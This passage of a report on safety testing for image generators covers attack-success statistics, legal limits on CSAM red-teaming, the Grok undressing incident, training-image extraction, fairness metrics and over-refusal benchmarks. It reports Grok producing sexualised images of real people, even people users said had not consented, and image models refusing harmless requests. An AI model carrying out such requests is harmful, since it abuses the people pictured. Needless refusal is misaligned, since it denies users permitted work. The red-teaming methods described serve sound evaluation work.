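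The sexual category shows how little information a few failures provide. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of prompts, but the percentages fit 193 prompts, with four failures for Images 2.0 and one for Sunburst. Even if the prompt that defeated Sunburst also defeated Images 2.0, the systems would differ on only three prompts, and all three would favour the same system by chance 25% of the time. A test of this size could not have shown a fourfold reduction to be statistically significant.

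The extremism percentages are all multiples of 1/39, which suggests that the test used 39 prompts. If so, the improvement from 2.56% to zero is a difference of one prompt. Zero failures in 39 attempts is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%, since a system with that rate would pass all 39 about 6% of the time.

As a rule of thumb, if none of n independent prompts produces a failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A tester therefore needs about 300 prompts without a failure to support a claim of less than 1%, and about 3,000 for less than 0.1%. Extra seeds cannot replace extra prompts. Running 39 prompts with 20 seeds each produces 780 images, which give a good estimate of how those 39 prompts behave but little information about others.

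Even a large test supports claims only about prompts like the ones in it. OpenAI limits its findings to a fixed set of prompts and the configurations it tested. The 1.09% figure is not an upper limit for a persistent attacker, who can invent new prompts and repeat the ones that almost worked.

### What testers may not generate

Testers can't run these tests for CSAM, because a successful attack would create illegal material. A tester who gets dangerous instructions from an LLM can usually store them securely and delete them later, but making or possessing a picture from an image generator can itself be a crime.

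In *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, Stanford policy fellow Riana Pfefferkorn (2024) concludes that the US First Amendment, which guarantees free speech, protects some AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) but not all of it. Fake pornographic pictures of teenage girls, for instance, are not protected. This gives testers little legal security, because they can't know in advance what a model will produce.

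In January 2026, after people had used Grok to make sexualised pictures of children, Pfefferkorn wrote about the subject again in the New York Times. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes her argument that current laws don't adequately protect well-meaning testers or correctly distinguish them from malicious users. She says this scares companies away from rigorous testing. According to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, researchers at Stanford recommend a safe harbour that would let companies test their models for this material without fear of prosecution.

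British law is stricter about the images themselves. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that creating or possessing such images is illegal even if the child is entirely fictional. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) argues that an American court ruling on them would fail in Britain, so a company with testers in both countries can't rely on American decisions alone.

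The UK has, however, begun to create an exception for testers. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the government provide a legal defence for people it authorises to test whether a technology can create prohibited material. The government can attach conditions to an authorisation, make it an offence to break them, charge fees and withdraw the authorisation. A government press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

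Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only gives ministers the power to make regulations. The government does not appear to have published any yet. Testers cannot use the defence until it publishes regulations and authorises their organisation under them. AISI says it will help design the conditions, which should prevent leaks, set clear limits on the tests and protect researchers' wellbeing.

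The scheme could also help with other tests, because the Act's relevant offences include creating fake intimate images of adults and possessing extreme pornography. They also include a new offence, not yet in force, of making or possessing an image generator adapted to produce child abuse images. This offence matters for open models because testers have to carry out further training to find out whether it defeats a safeguard. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* confirms that the defence could cover possessing such a generator for testing.

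In the meantime, according to AISI, most companies must rely on "indirect and imperfect methods". One published example is the experiment by Creţu and colleagues described earlier, which used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for the forbidden combination. A developer can also test individual safeguards, for example by measuring how well a classifier recognises children in ordinary, lawful photographs.

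Each substitute can miss failures. A model that can combine children with glasses can probably make other combinations too, but a model that fails to do so may still make the forbidden one. A classifier that recognises children in school portraits may miss them in sexual images, which look very different. Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, an industry guide, advises testers to imitate how offenders behave while staying within the law, but these two aims conflict for CSAM.

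OpenAI reports that it runs several sets of evaluations for higher-risk categories involving minors, but the Images 2.5 card doesn't include their results. A company that wants to rely on such tests should ask its supplier what it used in place of the real material, how often the safeguards failed on those substitutes, and why it expects the results to hold for the real material.

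## Testing for harm that needs no attack

An attack test measures how often someone can get a forbidden request past a product's safeguards. A system can do well on every jailbreak benchmark and still cause harm when no one attacks it. It may carry out a harmful request, such as editing a photo of a stranger to make them look naked, or respond to a harmless request in a harmful way, such as by drawing nearly every judge as a man.

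### Plain requests to Grok

Just before Christmas 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, gained an "edit image" button. It let users alter any picture on the platform without the consent of the people in it, and complaints of abuse soon followed, according to an AFP report in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*.

For weeks, users had Grok undress women and children in photographs by typing simple requests. Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh estimated that Grok was producing about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour, or about 160,000 a day at that rate, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators*. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

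X first limited image editing to paying subscribers. According to Thubron's *X blocks Grok from generating revealing images of real people*, the limit stopped free users only when they asked Grok in a public reply. They could still edit pictures on the desktop site or by pressing on an image in the app, and the separate Grok app had not changed.

In mid-January, X announced that it had blocked all users, including paying ones, from editing images to put real people in revealing clothing. In countries where such pictures are illegal, it also blocked new images of real people in underwear or bikinis. Elon Musk, who owns X, asked users whether anyone could "actually break Grok image moderation". He was treating the problem as one of attacks, although until then users had not needed to get around the moderation to make these images.

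Reporters soon found gaps. Thubron cites The Verge, which found that free accounts in the UK could still undress real women, often after a change of wording. Reuters found that Grok kept sexualising people even when users said those people had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026). Reuters' finding is more damning because safeguards usually fail on consent when the system cannot know whether it was given, but here users had told Grok that it was not.

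In June, a WIRED investigation found sexualised deepfakes of famous women still on Grok's platform (IBTimes UK, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, 2026). xAI then removed the material at the links WIRED had found. Old pictures can stay online after a generator stops making new ones, so the finding is better evidence that xAI cleaned up old images poorly than that its filter failed.

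### Why a jailbreak score would have missed it

Calculating an attack success rate requires a definition of a violation. X said it had zero tolerance for non-consensual nudity, but its product carried out requests for it. Testers who inferred the rules from the product's behaviour would have counted no violations. If they had used the written rule instead, they would have found that attacks succeeded constantly, but a benchmark that sends only disguised prompts would not have shown that ordinary requests succeeded too.

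In a simple test for this kind of failure, the tester lists what each feature lets people do, writes the most obvious harmful request in ordinary words, and sends it with a photograph of an actor who has agreed to take part. A second version of the request adds that the person shown has not consented. The tester sends both versions through every route to the generator, including the website, the app, public replies and the programming interface. X's first restriction would have failed this test on the desktop site.

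Somebody also has to run the test and act on the result. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate puts Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million in the last quarter of that year.

### Where the regulators' cases stand

Neither of the two main cases against X appears to have produced a finding yet. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened its case on 12 January 2026 and narrowed it on 14 October (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It had found that some accounts without a verified age could reach pornography on X. After X fixed this, Ofcom set aside the duties specific to children and is now examining whether X protected people in the UK from illegal content. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to believe that X failed, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before the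 final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The British case does not cover image creation in the separate Grok app. Ofcom attributes this to gaps in how the Online Safety Act treats chatbots. The company, now called SpaceXAI, nevertheless restricted pictures of real people in revealing clothes in that app and later barred users with UK internet addresses from making or viewing pornography there.

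The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). An official told reporters that X's countermeasures had not convinced the Commission (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*). In early December, Vergnolle still described the outcome as open.

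Part of what went wrong, according to Vergnolle's study, is that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. EU law requires X to identify and reduce the risks of its service each year. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. The Commission has yet to decide whether she is right.

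Data-protection authorities treat the pictures as a possible misuse of personal data. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* described inquiries in Ireland and the UK in May 2026. The Irish inquiry concerns a company's duty to carry out an impact assessment before it starts any high-risk processing of personal data. Like the EU's risk reports, an impact assessment covers what ordinary use of a feature could do to people, which a jailbreak score can't measure.

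### Memorised training images

An image generator can reproduce a training picture almost exactly for a user who only typed a caption. If the picture is a photograph of a private person or a copyrighted work, the output harms that person or the copyright owner, though the user never intended it.

With an LLM, a tester can enter the beginning of a training document and check whether the model continues it word for word. Pictures need a measure of distance, because a copy may differ slightly in every pixel. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, counted a training image x as extracted if they could generate a picture x̂, without using x, such that

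√[(1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²] ≤ δ

Here n is the number of colour values and δ is a small threshold. Two different photographs with large white backgrounds can also be close by this measure, so during the search the researchers divided each picture into tiles and used the tile with the largest difference.

They tested Stable Diffusion in the following way:

1. They took the captions of the 350,000 images that occurred most often in the training data.
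2. They generated 500 pictures from each caption with different seeds, 175 million in all.
3. They looked for captions that kept producing nearly the same picture, since a memorised image tends to return whatever the seed.
4. They compared those pictures with the originals.

The strict distance test found 94 copies, and inspection by eye raised the total to 109, or about one in 3,200 of the images tested. That rate probably overstates memorisation across the whole dataset, because models memorise repeated images most easily. The total of 109 is still too low, because the search left out rarer images and pictures that copy only a face or a logo.

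Newer tests take much less computation. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measures the difference between the model's noise estimates with and without the prompt, which classifier-free guidance amplifies. This difference is unusually large for a memorised caption, because the prompt pulls the image towards one picture whatever the starting noise. A developer can compute the difference in the first steps of generation and stop before the picture appears.

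Removing a memorised image has proved harder than detecting it. *Finding Dori* (2025) examined defences that delete the weights thought to store such an image. The models reproduced the image again after small changes to the embedding of the original prompt. After concept erasure, a search of encoded prompts likewise brought back concepts that ordinary prompts did not.

OpenAI filters personal information out of its training data but publishes no extraction test for Images 2.0 or 2.5. Outsiders can't easily repeat the 2023 experiment on these models because they don't have the training captions. A customer can ask the supplier whether it removed duplicates from the training data and how many copies of training images it found when it prompted the model with their captions.

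### Stereotypes and the choice of reference

To test for stereotypes, a tester writes prompts that don't mention gender, age or race, such as "a photo of a judge", generates many pictures from each, and records who appears in them. The test needs many pictures because it measures a proportion. If half of 20 pictures show men and half show women, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points. With 400 pictures, it falls to about 5.

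Researchers then compare the proportion with a reference, but they disagree about which reference is right. Nicoletti and Bass (2023), in Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse*, used US workforce statistics. About 3% of Stable Diffusion's pictures of judges showed women, while 34% of US judges were women.

Comparing a model's outputs with workforce statistics shows whether it exaggerates an existing imbalance, which is hard to defend on any view of fairness. But a model with users in 100 countries has no single workforce to match, and there are no official statistics for a prompt such as "an attractive person". A model that matched the statistics perfectly would also reproduce whatever discrimination shaped them.

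Equal shares avoid those difficulties and treat every group alike, but they are sometimes plainly wrong. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people after it depicted German soldiers of 1943 as Black and Asian. Equal shares make more sense when a prompt asks only for a doctor than when it specifies a time and place.

*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compares gender imbalances in Stable Diffusion's images with those in its training data. The model seemed to amplify the imbalances, but the effect shrank considerably when the researchers allowed for differences between the training captions and their test prompts, such as captions often mentioning gender when the prompts did not. Comparing images with training data helps a developer find the cause of a stereotype, but it is a poor test of fairness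 because a model that copies biased data would pass.

The choice of reference proportions depends on what the pictures are for. A publisher that illustrates labour statistics may want the real proportions, while a company that makes recruitment posters may prefer equal shares. Either way, the tester should publish the proportions it measured, so that readers can compare them with a different reference.

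### T2ISafety: fairness, privacy and ordinary harmful prompts

*T2ISafety*, by Li, Shi and colleagues, combines several of these tests in one benchmark of 2,669 prompts: 236 neutral ones for fairness, 1,787 for harmful content and 646 for privacy. Many come from public collections of prompts people wrote for image generators, so they are closer to plain requests than to jailbreaks. The privacy prompts cover public figures, identity documents and intellectual property, but not memorised photographs.

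The team also trained a judge called ImageGuard. Ten annotators helped label 68,000 images for it, with two people on each image and a third if the first two disagreed. General-purpose commercial models were unsuitable for judging fairness because they always refused to state the gender, age or race of the person in a picture.

For fairness, the benchmark uses equal shares as its reference. If P(x) is the share of pictures that show group x and Q(x) is the reference share, the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart they are:

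D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log[P(x) / Q(x)]

With n groups and equal shares, Q(x) is 1/n, and the divergence becomes log n − H(P), where H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x) is the entropy. It lies between 0 and log n, so dividing by log n gives a score from 0 to 1:

score = 1 − H(P) / log n

The score is 0 if every group appears equally often and 1 if only one group appears. A set of 80 men and 20 women scores 0.28. The next table gives results for six of the 15 models, all from 2024 or earlier. Lower is better for the fairness scores, and higher is better for the shares of safe pictures.

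| Model | Gender | Age | Race | Safe on harmful-content prompts | Safe on privacy prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.002 | 0.176 | 0.286 | 52.7% | 55.6% |
| SDXL | 0.090 | 0.230 | 0.288 | 82.6% | 67.2% |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.158 | 0.195 | 0.370 | 51.1% | 51.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.008 | 0.184 | 0.204 | 60.0% | 34.0% |
| PixArt-α | 0.168 | 0.357 | 0.833 | 50.1% | 35.6% |
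| Show-o | 0.394 | 0.345 | 0.538 | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Most models did worst on race. PixArt-α scored 0.833, which is what a model would score if 95% of its pictures showed one of the benchmark's five racial groups and the other four shared the remaining 5%. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium had the best race score and the worst privacy score of all 15 models, so a single overall safety score would have hidden both results. Show-o had the best privacy score, perhaps because it is worse at drawing recognisable people and characters.

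On harmful-content prompts, SDXL-Turbo, a faster version of SDXL, had a share of safe pictures more than 30 percentage points lower than SDXL's. An operator that switches to a faster variant should therefore repeat its tests. Li and colleagues also applied four suppression methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5. MACE worked best, raising the share of safe pictures from 52.7% to 79.9%, but SDXL did slightly better without any such method. ESD, another of the four, raised the safe share for violence only from 42.8% to 45.8%.

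A model can score poorly on fairness even if it mirrors the population exactly. In a hypothetical country where 60% of people belong to one group and 10% to each of four others, such a model would score 0.24, worse than Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. A tester can replace Q with real population shares, but dividing by log n then no longer guarantees a score below 1.

A good score can also hide a stereotype. If a model draws every nurse as a woman and every engineer as a man, and the test contains equal numbers of nurses and engineers, the pooled gender score is a perfect 0. Testers should therefore score each prompt separately.

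Errors by the judge tend to make a biased model look fairer. If a model draws only men and the judge mistakes one in ten for a woman, the model's bias score drops from 1 to 0.53. ImageGuard achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.869 on fairness. It did better than general-purpose models on fairness, harmful content and privacy, but mainly on images its own developers had collected and labelled.

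### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

Over-refusal also affects users who are not attacking the model. *OVERT* (2025) tests image generators for it using 4,600 prompts, in nine categories, that sound harmful but are not. It includes another 1,785 prompts that are genuinely harmful, so a tester can also measure how often a model fails to refuse those.

The benchmark showed over-refusal in several leading models and across many categories. Rewriting the prompts to reduce over-refusal often lost their original meaning, which is also a risk with safe completions.

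*OVERT* consists of text prompts, so an operator that offers photo editing has to add its own cases. These should cover restrictions like X's January ban on putting real people in bikinis, which protects someone whose colleague uploads her portrait but also stops a swimwear model from editing her own photographs. Such a ban may be reasonable after what happened on X, but the operator should know how many legitimate users it blocks.

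### Testing what an image model knows

Some LLM tests, such as dangerous-capability evaluations, transfer to image generators with little change. These evaluations measure whether a model has knowledge or skills that could help someone cause severe harm, whether or not its safeguards would block their use. An image model that can write a full page of legible text may have such knowledge too.

For Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make biotoxins and other dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert reviewed the images and found a limited number accurate enough to potentially help. OpenAI then applied the safeguards it uses for models with "High" biological capability. It also tested its monitor on 772 images from this risk category and reports that recall and precision were comparable to those of its text-based systems, but gives no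 figures.

The main strength of this method is that the expert judged the pictures, including the diagrams, as a user would see them. But OpenAI does not publish how many pictures the expert reviewed, and an accurate infographic may add little to what a user could find with a search engine. To measure how much the pictures help, researchers would have to compare novices who have them with novices who have only ordinary sources.

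To test Images 2.5, OpenAI used questions it already had for language models and had the model draw its reasoning and answer. Neither version reached the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution. In April, OpenAI had not considered cybersecurity a meaningful risk, because an image model can't write and run code in a way that would scale up attacks, but by September OpenAI was testing for that risk.

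Testers can compare an image model with an LLM by having it draw its answers, because the questions and the grading are the same. But illegible drawings can lower the score. If a model knows 60% of the answers but draws only 90% of those legibly, it scores 54%. Testers can estimate this loss by asking the model to draw answers that the prompt already contains, which helps them distinguish poor lettering from missing knowledge.

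### From a failure rate to an amount of harm

The tests so far produce rates, but the harm to the public also depends on how many people use a product and what they ask for. As an approximation,

unsafe pictures per week = N · s · f

where N is the number of pictures people request each week, s is the share of requests that resemble the test prompts, and f is the failure rate on those prompts.

When it launched Images 2.5 in September 2026, OpenAI reported that people create more than 3 billion images a week with its tools. The failure rates on its adversarial prompts were 1.09% for Sunburst and 1.41% for Flare. OpenAI has not published s, so the table uses invented values. The table also treats every image as a separate request.

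| Share of requests like the test prompts | Such requests per week | Unsafe pictures shown at 1.09% | Unsafe pictures shown at 1.41% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000,000 | 32,700 | 42,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | about 3,300 | about 4,200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30,000 | about 330 | about 420 |

The unknown share affects the total far more than the difference between the two models does. The total also grows as people make more images. At 4 billion images a week, the 3,300 in the middle row becomes about 4,400, even though the safeguards work as well as before. Over-refusals grow in the same way. If the system wrongly refused one permitted request in 1,000, about 3 million requests would fail each week.

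Even an accurate count gives every unsafe picture the same weight. A gory battle scene that one user sees and deletes does much less harm than a fake nude of a girl that reaches everyone at her school. Operators should therefore count each category separately and also try to find out how far pictures of real people spread.

### Measuring harm in real use

To estimate s or count the harmful pictures directly, someone has to examine a sample of what people actually generate. AI Forensics did this for Grok with 50,000 posts from the last week of 2025, as described in Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. People wore "minimal attire" in 53% of the images. Of those people, 81% appeared to be women, and 2% of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger, according to Google's Gemini model. About 6% showed public figures, a third of them political.

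These figures describe what users were doing with the product at the time, which no jailbreak benchmark could have measured. But they do not show how many of the people pictured had consented, and some users may have edited pictures of themselves. The method also worked only because Grok posted its pictures in public. When people generate images in private chats, only the operator can sample them.

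A simple random sample is inefficient when harm is rare. If one picture in 900,000 is unsafe, as in the middle row of the table, a reviewer who looks at 10,000 will almost certainly find none. The operator can instead divide the pictures into groups by risk, sample each group, and scale up the results:

estimated total = Σ N_h · (k_h / n_h)

Group h contains N_h pictures, of which reviewers examine n_h and find k_h harmful.

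In an invented example, a classifier marks 10,000 of 1,000,000 pictures as risky. Reviewers examine 1,000 of the marked pictures and 1,000 of the unmarked ones, and find 50 harmful pictures in the first sample and one in the second. Scaled to the full groups, this gives estimates of 500 harmful pictures among the marked and 990 among the unmarked, so the classifier missed about two thirds of the estimated total. The 990 is very uncertain because it rests on one picture, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 5,500. The reviewers would therefore do better to spend their next hours on the unmarked pictures than on the marked ones.

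Reviewing a sample of users' private pictures intrudes on those users, so an operator has to limit who sees the pictures and how long it keeps them. Reviewers can't tell from a picture whether the people shown consented, so the operator depends on reports from those people, who may find out late or never. A small number of reports can therefore mean either that a product is safe or that its victims don't know about the pictures.

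An operator should also measure how long it takes to correct a failure, from the first report until the same request no longer works by any route. On X, the mid-January restrictions came about three weeks after the edit button, and reporters could still get around them.

A short response time alone is not enough. In May 2026, X promised Ofcom that it would review reports of suspected illegal hate and terror content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. Its first quarterly figures met those targets, but Ofcom remained concerned about how effectively X took the illegal material down and is checking the figures against its own tests. For an image generator, the equivalent check is to repeat the reported request after the repair, with new seeds and different wording.

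### What attack tests do better

Attack tests can be repeated, unlike real use, so OpenAI could run the same prompts on Images 2.0 and both versions of 2.5 and compare the results directly. If user reports fall by half between two versions, the safeguard may have improved, but the drop may also be due to a holiday, a less visible report button or a group of abusers moving to another service.

They can also find failures that no user has discovered, whereas a sample of last month's pictures contains only what people tried that month. It would be reckless to wait for a case to appear in the sample when the harm is rare and severe, such as instructions for a biological weapon.

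Most importantly, a developer can run attack tests before release, when a failure has not yet harmed anyone. This matters most for open models, because the developer has no traffic to sample after publication. The plain-request test also belongs before release, and it needs no special skill. Testers could have found the problem with Grok's new button before Christmas by trying it on a photograph of a consenting colleague.
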